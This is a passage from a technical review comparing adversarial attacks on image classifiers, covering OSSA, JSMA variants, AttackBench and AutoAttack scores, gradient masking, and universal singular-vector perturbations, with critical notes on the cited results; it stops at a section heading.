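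The table has no error bars. If Zhao and colleagues used all 10,000 test images, the standard error of the difference between two fooling rates is about 0.3 percentage points. The CIFAR-10 gap of 2.64 points is far larger than that, but the MNIST gap of 0.70 is only a little over twice as large. On ImageNet, the step lengths are rounded to two decimals, so the true gap could be anywhere from 0 to 0.02. The standard error accounts only for chance in which images are in the test set. Each row comes from a single trained network, and another training run could give different numbers.

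The gain on ImageNet also took a lot of computation. FGM needs one gradient, while the fastest version of OSSA took about 3.15 seconds per image. At that speed, attacking the 50,000 validation images would take 44 hours, and the steps would be only 0.01 shorter on average. Zhao and colleagues give no time for FGM. The two methods were likely to perform similarly anyway, since the sampled version of OSSA mostly reduces to FGM when the network is confident.

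Zhao and colleagues' table shows that, on two small undefended networks, a single step along the eigenvector could be somewhat shorter than a single step along the gradient and still fool the network. Their conclusion that eigenvectors characterise a network's robustness better than gradients do is broader than this result supports.

### More steps and stronger rivals

Zhao and colleagues also applied OSSA repeatedly, computing a new eigenvector at each step, and compared it with iterative FGM, which they call BIM. They plotted the misclassification rate against the number of steps but gave no numerical results. The step size is unclear because the text gives 0.05, while the caption gives 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125 for the three datasets.

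Comparing the attacks by number of steps favours OSSA, because each of its steps takes more computation. With ten classes, an exact OSSA step needs ten gradients, so BIM could take ten steps for the same number of backward passes. A plot of the fooling rate against the number of gradients would have been a fairer test.

The only other baseline in the attack tests was a targeted gradient step, taken once or repeatedly, towards a wrong class chosen at random. This is a weak baseline because a random class is often far from the original image. The tests did not include PGD, DeepFool or the Carlini-Wagner attack, although the paper discusses the last two. Zhao and colleagues ran an optimisation-based attack in a separate experiment on detecting adversarial examples, but did not report how large its changes were.

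These omissions matter because the table scores attacks by the smallest $L_2$ change, and FGM is not a strong method for finding it. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) measured how far several attacks had to move an image to fool a network, and found that FGSM and even PGD were sometimes misleading about the nearest decision boundary, compared with the Carlini-Wagner attack.

A follow-up by some of OSSA's authors gives a rough idea of what the missing rivals would have scored. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue*, ran a library of standard attacks on an MNIST network similar to LeNet. Their $L_2$ distances, such as 0.00584 for FGM, are too small to be lengths and look like mean squared changes per pixel. Converted on that assumption, the typical lengths are:

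| Attack on the undefended MNIST network | Approximate $L_2$ length |
|---|---|
| FGM | 2.14 |
| DeepFool | 1.30 |
| BIM ($L_2$ version) | 1.11 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.07 |

The converted figure for FGM is close to the 2.11 that Zhao and colleagues measured, which supports the assumption. The two networks differ, so OSSA's 1.80 doesn't strictly belong in this table. Still, OSSA's step was 15% shorter than FGM's, while the steps of BIM and the Carlini-Wagner attack were about half as long as FGM's.

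### A network that resists OSSA but not FGM

Shen and colleagues based their defence on OSSA's theory. They added a penalty to the training loss that was meant to keep the largest Fisher eigenvalue small, then attacked the retrained MNIST network. With the strongest penalty they plotted, OSSA fooled the network on fewer than 10% of the images at a perturbation $L_2$ length of 6, more than three times the average length OSSA had needed on LeNet-5. With a slightly weaker penalty, FGM, FGSM and the targeted gradient step each fooled the network on more than 60% of the images at the same length.

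The standard attacks also succeeded with much smaller changes. On a network with a slightly stronger penalty, the average change (converted as before) was about 2.5 for FGM and 1.3 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. Shen and colleagues call the difference between OSSA and the other attacks reasonable because the theory behind OSSA inspired the defence, but they don't investigate how the network resists OSSA.

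This is the clearest result against testing a network with OSSA alone. That test would have made this network look nearly immune, although a single gradient step could fool it. The experiment used one small network trained specifically to resist OSSA, so it doesn't show that OSSA would fail against other defences. But a defender can choose the training method, and a good test has to work on networks that someone has tried to protect.

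### Tests by other researchers

In *Canonical foliations of neural networks*, Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022) tested OSSA independently of Zhao and colleagues, but as a baseline for their own two-step version. Their attack uses part of the $L_2$ budget to move along OSSA's eigenvector and the rest for a second move that corrects for how the Fisher matrix changes along the way. It had a higher fooling rate than OSSA at every budget they tried on MNIST. They relied on Zhao and colleagues for the claim that OSSA beats gradient steps. Their result shows that the eigenvector at the clean image becomes a less effective direction as the step gets longer. The same is true of the gradient, which is why BIM improves on FGM.

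No published test appears to compare OSSA, or a singular-vector attack on single images, with many-step PGD at the same budget. Khrulkov and Oseledets designed their singular-vector attack to find one perturbation for many images. *Information-Geometric Inverse Distillation for Enhancing Adversarial Transferability* (2025) uses directions to which the Fisher matrix is sensitive, but does so to fool other networks.

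Two papers from 2026 came close to making the comparison. Wei and colleagues trained networks on signed steps along the Fisher eigenvector, then tested them with the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. Their scores measure how well the training worked, but not the eigenvector's strength as an attack. In *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues computed the largest Fisher eigenvalue for networks that they also attacked with 20-step PGD. They used the eigenvalue only to measure robustness and did not attack along its eigenvector.

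Zhang and colleagues do provide a recent comparison of costs, from 500 images in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes:

| Running time (units not stated) | ResNet-18 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83 | 234 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96 | 172 |
| Largest Fisher eigenvalue | 267 | 310 |

Estimating the eigenvalue took 3.2 times as long as PGD on ResNet-18 and 1.3 times as long on ViT-B/16, a transformer. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of that time to limited GPU memory, and an attacker who needs the eigenvector could use a different algorithm. But on current hardware, too, many steps of PGD can apparently take less time than one good estimate from the Fisher matrix.

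So the published results show OSSA beating only single-step gradient attacks, which are much weaker than many-step PGD. The missing comparison with PGD might still show only a small difference in direction, because iterative attacks lined up closely with the leading singular vectors in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*.

### JSMA and its variants

JSMA has been tested more than OSSA, though mostly against other attacks that try to change few pixels. In its original MNIST test, JSMA succeeded 97.10% of the time. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) repeated that test in *Probabilistic Jacobian-Based Saliency Maps Attacks*, using two trained copies of the same LeNet-5 design. JSMA succeeded 96.7% of the time on the copy that classified 98.94% of the clean test digits correctly, and 87.34% of the time on the copy that classified 99.49% correctly.

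They tested one copy on 1,000 digits and the other on nearly the whole test set, but this difference is unlikely to explain a gap of more than nine points. Retraining the same design therefore seems to have changed JSMA's score by over three times the largest gap between FGM's and OSSA's fooling rates. This makes it risky to draw conclusions from one trained network per dataset.

Combey and colleagues also tried to improve JSMA. The original adds up the logit slopes of all the non-target classes with equal weight, so a class with almost no probability counts as much as the main rival. Weighted JSMA multiplies each slope by the class's probability. Taylor JSMA also favours pixels that are far from full brightness, since these have more room to change. Both did better than the original on the test images:

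| | JSMA | Weighted JSMA | Taylor JSMA | Carlini-Wagner $L_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, success rate | 87.34% | 96.98% | 98.68% | Not tested |
| MNIST, values changed | 44.6 | 38.1 | 35.5 | Not tested |
| CIFAR-10, success rate | 84.91% | 94.99% | 96.96% | 99.89% |
| CIFAR-10, values changed | 46.1 | 38.8 | 37.5 | 25.0 |

The averages cover only successful attacks, which makes the original JSMA look better than it should, since it failed more often and probably on the harder images. The Carlini-Wagner attack changed a third fewer values than Taylor JSMA, but Combey and colleagues ran it on only 100 images because it took about an hour and a half to produce nine adversarial examples from one image. The new variants took 100 seconds.

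The trade-off was better in an untargeted test on 1,000 German traffic signs. The Carlini-Wagner attack changed 13.6 values on average and took 260,751 seconds, or about three days. Taylor JSMA changed 15.9 values and took 660 seconds, and its success rate was one percentage point lower. Combey and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks, like the original JSMA, do not scale to large images.

### Comparing logits with the loss inside JSMA

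Combey and colleagues justify the weighting with the derivative of the target's log-probability:

$$\frac{\partial \ln p_t}{\partial x_i} = (1-p_t)\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{k\neq t} p_k\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}$$

The left-hand side is the negative gradient of the loss for the target class. Weighted JSMA uses the same quantities but multiplies the two logit terms instead of subtracting one from the other. The improvement therefore brings JSMA closer to a targeted loss-gradient attack.

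The version of JSMA that uses probabilities is a loss-gradient attack limited to two pixels at a time. It picks the two pixels that raise $p_t$ fastest, and since $\nabla p_t = p_t\nabla\ln p_t$, these pixels also lower the target's loss fastest. Wiyatno and Xu tested the probability and logit versions on the same networks, so they in effect compared the two families under an $L_0$ measure, although they did not present their results that way.

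These are the average numbers of values changed by the versions that brighten pixels and by Maximal JSMA, which can brighten or darken them. Every attack fooled the networks on at least 99.9% of the images.

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, probabilities | 17.9 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Targeted, logits | 52.0 | 45.1 | 42.2 |
| Non-targeted, probabilities | 18.8 | 18.9 | 18.6 |
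| Non-targeted, logits | 20.0 | 19.6 | 22.6 |
| Maximal, probabilities | 14.1 | 18.8 | 19.1 |
| Maximal, logits | 15.3 | 22.0 | 25.7 |

The targeted attacks needed 2.6 to 2.9 times as many changes when they used logits instead of probabilities. In the non-targeted versions, which lower the output for the correct class, probabilities still did better in every pair, but only by 4% to 18%. The large targeted gap is therefore probably due to the way JSMA adds up logit slopes rather than a general weakness of logits.

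Maximal JSMA changed the fewest values on MNIST, but the targeted probability version changed fewer on the other two datasets. Wiyatno and Xu gave the targeted attacks an advantage by keeping only the easiest target for each image, which an attacker can find only by trying every target.

The ranking reversed on networks protected by defensive distillation. Attacks that used probabilities succeeded on at most 5% of the images, while those that used logits succeeded on at least 95.6%. The extreme logits that had disabled attacks on the cross-entropy loss also disabled the probability version of JSMA, as expected from the link between these attacks.

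### Why a pixel count says little about FGSM or PGD

JSMA and FGSM can hardly work within each other's budgets. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 8 out of 255, JSMA could use only pixels that are already almost white. With an $L_0$ budget of 40 pixels, an ordinary FGSM step would exceed the limit. One attack's success rate under its own budget therefore doesn't help predict the other's success rate under that budget.

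Combey and colleagues nevertheless compared non-targeted Taylor JSMA with FGSM, with no cap on the number of pixels JSMA could change. For FGSM they kept the budget that gave the best results:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor JSMA, success rate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Taylor JSMA, mean $L_2$ | 3.49 | 2.93 | 2.88 |
| FGSM, success rate | 93.2% | 88.2% | 99.5% |
| FGSM, mean $L_2$ | 12.80 | 2.74 | 32.54 |
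| FGSM, $L_\infty$ budget | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

Combey and colleagues write that their attack has better $L_2$ scores than FGSM, but FGSM's score is lower on CIFAR-10. FGSM's budgets of 0.75 and 0.9 would turn a black pixel nearly white, so its large $L_2$ scores reflect steps that few people would call small. They also gave FGSM the same budget for every image in a dataset, while JSMA stopped as soon as it succeeded.

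Even within one method, an attacker can make a perturbation smaller in one norm by letting it grow in another. When Wiyatno and Xu let Maximal JSMA move CIFAR-10 pixels in steps of 0.1, with a limit of 0.5 on each, the average number of changed values rose from 17.4 to 23.3, while the average $L_2$ length fell by a factor of four, from 2.16 to 0.54.

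## Benchmarks that give every attack the same budget

Uneven tests like the one between Taylor JSMA and FGSM are common in papers that introduce new attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why results from different papers are hard to compare. Researchers attack different networks and score success in different ways. They rely on library versions of older attacks that nobody has checked against the original code. They also let some attacks do far more computation than others. An attack listed with 100 steps may take more than 100 in total, because it restarts several times from random points or is rerun to tune a setting.

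### AttackBench

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) limits every attack to 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward and backward passes. An attack that computes one gradient per step can therefore take 1,000 steps. Once an attack reaches the limit, the benchmark returns the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack's code keeps running but makes no progress. The benchmark scores the smallest successful change the attack found at any point, even if the attack ended on a larger one.

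The benchmark runs attacks with a fixed perturbation budget, such as FGSM and PGD, at about ten budgets each so that they can be compared on the size of the change. It doubles or halves the budget until it brackets the smallest one that works, then narrows the gap. PGD's 1,000 steps are split into ten runs of 100.

To score an attack on one network, let $d_i$ be the size of the change it needed on image $i$, and $d_i^*$ the smallest change that any tested attack found for that image. Let $\epsilon_0$ be the largest of the $d_i^*$. The optimality score is then

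$$\xi = \frac{\sum_i \max(0,\ \epsilon_0 - d_i)}{\sum_i (\epsilon_0 - d_i^*)}$$

where the sums cover the images that the network classifies correctly. (Cinà and colleagues define the score with areas under curves of robust accuracy, which gives the same number.) Suppose the smallest known changes for three images are 1, 2 and 4. An attack that finds 2, 2 and 4 scores 0.8, and one that needs twice the smallest change every time scores 0.4. The formula has a weakness, because the hardest image alone sets $\epsilon_0$. If that image needs a far larger change than the rest, the scores of all successful attacks bunch together near 1.

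The benchmark covers 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. These are the CIFAR-10 scores in percent, averaged over the five networks, for the best implementation of each attack:

| Attack | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, aimed at several classes in turn | 97.6 | 92.2 |
| APGD | 97.5 | 92.9 |
| DDN | Not applicable | 92.9 |
| BIM | 94.6 | 88.3 |
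| PGD | 93.2 | 83.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 63.0 | 81.8 |
| FGSM or FGM | 62.9 | 38.2 |
| DeepFool | 46.8 | 40.7 |

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. DDN takes fixed-length steps along the loss gradient, shrinking its $L_2$ budget if the last step fooled the network and enlarging it if not. The Carlini-Wagner attack scores lower than its reputation suggests, partly because its whole search is limited here to 2,000 passes, while the original tests used 200,000 steps per image.

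The best attack also depends on the norm. The PDPGD attack scored 93.2% under $L_1$, the highest of any attack, but only 39.3% under $L_0$, where σ-zero led with 98.4%. On ImageNet, APGD aimed at several classes again led under $L_\infty$, with 99.2%.

Two versions of the same attack can differ more in score than two different attacks. Under $L_1$ on CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in ART, a widely used library, scored about 26%. That version restarts five times by default, which used up the allowance before it could try smaller perturbation budgets. On ImageNet under $L_\infty$, one version of APGD scored 97% and another 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues note that the better one used a different loss, but the two versions scored almost the same on CIFAR-10, so the loss may not be the only cause.

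Scores in the lower half of the tables may be unreliable. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, one broken version of APGD computed no gradients and counted as successful only on the 5.2% of images that the network already got wrong. By the formula it should score zero, but its score in the $L_2$ table is 66.2%, well above FGM's 45.5%. The error probably involves images on which an attack fails, so it should have little effect on the scores of attacks that succeed on nearly every image.

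### No scores for output-sensitivity attacks

AttackBench has no results for output-sensitivity attacks. It lists JSMA but has no $L_0$ results for it, and it lists no attack based on the Fisher information matrix or on the Jacobian's leading singular vector.

FGM's result allows a rough guess at how OSSA would do, because AttackBench, like Zhao and colleagues, searched for the shortest FGM step that worked. In Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, OSSA's steps were 5% shorter than FGM's. If the advantage were similar on the networks in AttackBench, a single OSSA step would score a little above FGM's 38.2% and far below the 92.9% of DDN and APGD.

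Repeated OSSA steps would do better, but they would use up the budget quickly. 2,000 passes would allow roughly 170 exact steps with ten classes, but only one with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

### How the optimiser and the norm change the result

Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, kept the usual cross-entropy loss and changed only the method used to maximise it. At each step, a Frank-Wolfe attack finds the perturbation within the budget that maximises a linear approximation of the loss, then moves part of the way towards it. This keeps the attack within the budget without the projection that PGD needs. Under $L_1$, the perturbation found at each step changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient in absolute value.

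With ten steps and an $L_1$ budget of 64/255, Frank-Wolfe lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 from 94.37% to 92.08%, while PGD lowered it only to 94.19%. On average, Frank-Wolfe changed 2.78 values per image, while PGD spread the same very small budget over 2,957 values, so thinly that it had almost no effect.

This shows that the optimiser can matter a lot under $L_1$, but the PGD in this test was a weak baseline. The study did not include APGD-$L_1$, a version of APGD built for this norm. It also reports that Frank-Wolfe was about 100 times as fast as PGD, but it is hard to attribute that speed to the method. FGSM needs one gradient and no projection, just like a single Frank-Wolfe step, yet the same table lists FGSM at 154 milliseconds and Frank-Wolfe at 1.27. The difference must come largely from how the attacks were programmed or batched. For a vision transformer, the ten-step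 Frank-Wolfe row repeats the ResNet-56 accuracies exactly, probably because of a copying mistake, so the claim that Frank-Wolfe was clearly the strongest attack there has little support.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, compared three attacks made for $L_1$, with budgets of 4 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. The order of the attacks changed with the network:

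| Success rate | APGD-$L_1$ | SLIDE | FMN-$L_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 96.04% | 90.80% | 95.98% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 89.03% | 86.29% | 89.69% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 63.50% | 71.12% | 76.00% |

They then limited how far any single pixel value could move, while keeping the total budget the same. Across 18 combinations of attack and undefended network, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success with caps of 32/255 or less. On the ViT, the cap raised APGD-$L_1$'s success from 63.50% to 67.25%. Every change that the cap allows was also available without it, so the uncapped attack had missed some successful changes. Even a well-regarded optimiser can fall clearly short of the strongest attack possible within a budget, so a comparison of two attack directions can easily end up measuring the difference between two optimisers.

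### AutoAttack

AttackBench ranks attacks. Someone who wants to test a defence needs a good attack that works without tuning, and for this most researchers use AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss runs for 100 steps. It starts with a step size of twice the budget and checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57 and so on. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.
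- APGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss runs for 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB looks for the smallest change, not the highest loss. Like DeepFool, it linearises the boundary between two classes and steps towards it, but it also keeps pulling the result back towards the original image. It too tries nine target classes.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

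An image that survives all four takes about 8,800 passes, more than four times what AttackBench allows one attack.

DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio". If $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge z_{(3)}$ are the three largest logits, the untargeted version is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the logit margin that the Carlini-Wagner attack uses, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the logits' scale. If the logits are 10, 6 and 2 and the first class is correct, the DLR loss is −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves the predicted class and the DLR loss unchanged, but the cross-entropy loss falls from 0.018 to a number so small that a computer stores it as zero.

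Croce and Hein compared the losses and the step rules separately on 43 networks trained to resist $L_\infty$ attacks. With cross-entropy, APGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.00%, and the best fixed-step version of PGD reduced it to 54.84%. With the DLR loss, the figures were 48.53% and 50.47%. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR therefore lowered accuracy by 4.4 to 5.5 points, and switching from fixed-step PGD to APGD lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9.

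The full suite gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had published for all but one of 49 defended networks. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. Results on four CIFAR-10 networks show why the suite needs four attacks: the PGD-trained network of Mądry et al. and the defences of Atzmon et al., Pang et al. and Xiao et al.

| Accuracy | Mądry | Atzmon | Pang | Xiao |
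|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.14% | 81.30% | 93.52% | 79.28% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 79.67% | 89.48% | 39.99% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 44.28% | 41.16% | 0.00% | 32.34% |
| FAB | 44.75% | 40.73% | 0.00% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 47.99% | 35.82% | 20.44% |
| All four together | 44.04% | 40.22% | 0.00% | 18.50% |
| Published before | 47.04% | 43.17% | 31.4% | 52.4% |

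Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other loss-gradient attack would do much better than PGD, and this held up fairly well on their own networks. AutoAttack lowered the measured robust accuracy by three points on CIFAR-10 and by about one point on MNIST, from 89.62% to 88.50%. The conjecture fails badly on Pang's network if the attacker may change the loss, since the same optimiser left robust accuracy at 89.48% with one loss and 0% with the other. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, matched or beat the three gradient-based attacks on all nine MNIST networks.

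AutoAttack became the usual test because nobody has to choose its settings, so a defender cannot choose weak ones by accident. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, uses it for every entry. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench lists 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks for an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

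*Auto-ART* (2026) took its test networks from a March 2026 snapshot of that list. Several strong entries had robust accuracies between 63.38% and 66.10%, though these are only a sample and may not include the leaderboard's best score. One of them classified 93.69% of clean images correctly and 63.89% under attack, so AutoAttack fooled it on about a third of the images it had classified correctly. A small network trained with ordinary PGD did much worse in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), with a robust accuracy of 46.95% at a budget of 8/255 and 22.29% at 16/255.

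### How gradient attacks overstate robustness

Atzmon's and Pang's networks look robust to APGD with cross-entropy because of gradient masking, in which the gradients mislead the attack even though adversarial examples exist within the budget. One common cause is a saturated softmax, as in defensive distillation. In the cross-entropy gradient, the correct logit's gradient is weighted by $p_y - 1$ and each rival's by $p_i$, and all these weights shrink towards zero as $p_y$ approaches 1. A network can push $p_y$ close to 1 by making its logits larger, without changing any predictions. Croce and Hein found that nearly every entry of the gradient was exactly zero on Atzmon's network, so PGD had almost no gradient to follow. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD work again.

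FGSM and PGD ignore the gradient's length, so a small gradient would do no harm if the computer stored it accurately. But in 32-bit arithmetic, when the correct logit leads by more than about 17, the correct class's probability $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 and the correct logit's part of the gradient disappears. The attack then follows a direction that raises the rival logits but ignores the correct one. When the lead exceeds about 104, the rivals' probabilities also round to zero and the whole gradient becomes zero.

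Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, worked out how to rescale the logits to keep this error small. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the two largest logits. Their loss multiplies all the logits by $c = t/\Delta$ and then applies cross-entropy, with $c$ treated as a constant in the gradient. While the network still predicts the right class, the useful part of the gradient is proportional to $c(1-p_y)$, where $p_y$ is computed after rescaling. Their bound on the relative error is smallest when $c(1-p_y)$ is largest.

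With two classes the factor is $t/(\Delta(1+e^t))$, which is largest at $t \approx 1.28$. For a gap of 20, this choice of $t$ makes the factor nearly seven million times larger than it is without rescaling. An earlier version of the loss, MIFPE, used $t = 1$, which gives a factor within 4% of the maximum. With ten classes and all nine wrong classes tied, the factor is largest at $t \approx 2.10$, and $t = 1$ gives only 70% of the maximum.

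Yu and colleagues report that the new loss beat cross-entropy, the Carlini-Wagner loss, DLR and MIFPE on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their bound treats the rounding error as a fixed amount, however small the gradient is. This is reasonable for the subtraction $p_y - 1$, but it overestimates the error in small numbers computed without such a subtraction, because floating-point formats keep about the same number of significant digits until a number becomes too small to store.

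Masking can also come from inside the network. Xiao's defence replaces the usual activation function with one that keeps only the largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the output jumps and the derivative at one point poorly predicts the output nearby. FAB failed on every image against this defence, while Square Attack, which needs no derivatives, did best. Randomised networks cause a third problem because the gradient changes from one run to the next. For those, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step, and AutoAttack reduced accuracy to more than 10 points below the published figure in seven of nine cases.

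### Which failures would affect a Fisher or Jacobian attack

The benchmarks do not include sensitivity-based attacks, so we have to infer most of the comparison from the formulas and from how related attacks behaved.

A saturated softmax should not affect the leading singular vector of the logit Jacobian, because the logits are computed before the softmax. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 multiplies the singular values by 1,000 but does not change the singular vectors. Two results support this. FAB, which also uses the logits' derivatives, broke Atzmon's and Pang's networks. The logit version of JSMA also kept working on defensively distilled networks, where the probability version nearly always failed.

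The Fisher matrix also depends on the probabilities, but rounding affects it less than it affects the cross-entropy gradient. For a confident network, $G$ is close to a sum over the wrong classes of $p_j$ times the outer product of $\nabla z_y - \nabla z_j$ with itself. Each term is tiny but has the right direction, and power iteration rescales its vector at every step. An exact OSSA step should therefore keep a usable direction until the lead reaches about 104, long after cross-entropy has lost part of its gradient. The sampled version would not have this advantage, because it would rely almost entirely on the predicted class's gradient, which rounding has damaged. The choice of sign could also fail, since the loss at the clean image and the loss after the step may both round to zero.

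Gradient masking inside the network should hurt both attacks, because they use the same derivatives as other gradient attacks. On a network with Xiao's defence, AttackBench gave DeepFool and the original FAB scores of about 1%, while the best version of APGD scored 95.8% under both $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. DeepFool divides by the length of a gradient to set its step length, so a misleading gradient can produce a step that is far too long. APGD limits the length of each step and computes a new gradient after it. OSSA also limits its step, but the single-step version cannot correct a bad direction. Power iteration would still converge, but to the leading eigenvector of a matrix that describes the network only at the clean image.

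## Experiments with one perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is one fixed change that an attacker adds to any image, including images the attacker has never seen. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found the first ones for ImageNet networks. Their method goes through a set of images and builds up a perturbation $v$ from DeepFool steps:

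1. Add $v$ to the next image. If the prediction changes, move on to another image.
2. Otherwise, run DeepFool from the perturbed image to find the smallest extra change that reaches the decision boundary.
3. Add that change to $v$ and project the result back into the perturbation budget.
4. Keep passing through the set until $v$ fools the network on the desired share of it.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the perturbations from 10,000 training images, ten from each class, with an $L_\infty$ limit of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. The perturbations fooled VGG-16 on 78.3% of the 50,000 validation images, VGG-19 on 77.8% and ResNet-152 on 84.0%. A network has many such perturbations. When the researchers shuffled the training images for GoogLeNet, they got new perturbations almost at right angles to the old ones.

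### Stacking the Jacobians

Khrulkov and Oseledets look for the direction that disturbs a hidden layer most on a whole batch of images. If $J(x_j)$ is the layer's Jacobian at image $j$, the attacker solves

$$\max_v \sum_{j=1}^{b}\|J(x_j)\,v\|_q^q \quad \text{such that} \quad \|v\|_p = 1$$

The sum equals $\|J_{\text{stack}}\,v\|_q^q$, where $J_{\text{stack}}$ is the $b$ Jacobians stacked vertically. The solution is therefore the leading $(p,q)$-singular vector of $J_{\text{stack}}$. The generalised power method finds it as it does for a single image, except that each update sums the contributions of all the images. The attack does not use labels or decision boundaries, and it never checks whether a prediction has changed.

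A small batch can be enough partly because each image adds many rows to the stack of Jacobians. At the second pooling layer of VGG-19, each image adds 401,408 rows, whereas DeepFool gets one direction at a time from each image. Early layers also respond to edges and textures that occur in most photographs, so their Jacobians should be similar from one image to the next. The extreme case is a network's first convolution. It is linear before the activation function, so its Jacobian is the same for every image and a single image is enough.

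### Fooling rates from 64 images

Khrulkov and Oseledets computed all their perturbations from the same 64 images, with $q = 10$ and the same $L_\infty$ budget of 10, and tested them on the 50,000 validation images. The best fooling rates were 52% on VGG-16, 60% on VGG-19 and 44% on ResNet50.

The choice of layer made a large difference:

| Layer attacked | VGG-16 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Second pooling layer | 52% | 60% |
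| Block 3, first convolution | 39% | 33% |
| Block 3, second convolution | 50% | 50% |
| Block 3, third convolution | 50% | 52% |

They conclude that layers near the input tend to give better perturbations. The ResNet50 results fit this, with 44% at the first convolution and 34% to 35% at three later layers. But the trend isn't smooth, since the worst VGG layer in the table comes right after the best one. If "conv1", their label for ResNet50's first convolution, means the convolution before its activation function, the 44% perturbation didn't depend on the 64 images.

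The number of images mattered much less. On VGG-19, 16 images already gave a fooling rate of 56%, and larger batches added little. Drawing new images between updates made almost no difference either. The fooling rate rose with $q$ up to about 5, where it reached roughly 63%. But Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, found that smaller values of $q$ worked better on most of the networks they tested.

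An attacker therefore has to choose the layer and $q$ for each network, and this choice also requires images. Khrulkov and Oseledets could compare layers on 50,000 images. With 64 images, the standard error of a fooling rate near 50% is about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to rule out a layer that gives 33% but too large to choose between layers that give 50% and 52%.

Khrulkov and Oseledets also write that the earlier method needed roughly 3,000 images for similar fooling rates. They took this number from a curve that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had plotted for GoogLeNet, a network Khrulkov and Oseledets did not attack. *Fast-UAP* (2019) reports that the earlier method needed about 6,500 images to reach a 60% fooling rate on ResNet-50, while its faster variant needed about 2,500. The number depends on the network, but the gap is large. In Khrulkov and Oseledets' own test,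 the earlier method took about ten minutes with 128 images and reached roughly 20%. They estimate that their method needs about one minute with 32 images to reach roughly 60%.

The advantage disappears when the attacker has many images. The singular-vector method levelled off at about 63% on VGG-19, while the earlier method reached 77.8% with 10,000 images.

### The same perturbation on other networks

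Khrulkov and Oseledets tested the best perturbation for each network on the other two:

| Perturbation computed on | Tested on VGG-16 | Tested on VGG-19 | Tested on ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 52% | 48% | 41% |
| VGG-19 | 60% | 60% | 47% |
| ResNet50 | 39% | 38% | 44% |

The VGG-19 perturbation fooled VGG-16 and ResNet50 more often than their own perturbations did, so the method missed stronger perturbations within the budget for those two networks. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that networks of all kinds learn to detect edges, so edge-like noise disturbs them all. In the cross-network tests of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who used 10,000 images and six networks, each network was most vulnerable to its own perturbation, although the VGG-19 perturbation still fooled VGG-16 on 73.5% of the images and ResNet-152 on 58.0%.

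Singular vectors transferred less well between newer networks. Kuvshinova and colleagues computed them on nine networks, including two transformers, and tested each on the other eight. Most fooling rates were between 7% and 35%, but perturbations from DenseNet161 and ResNet152 fooled InceptionV3 on 90% and 88% of the images. InceptionV3's own perturbation fooled it on only 28%. InceptionV3 takes larger images than most of the other networks, so Kuvshinova and colleagues had to crop or pad the perturbations to fit. They don't explain the two high rates, and an error in this step could have caused them.

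### Singular vectors of finished attacks

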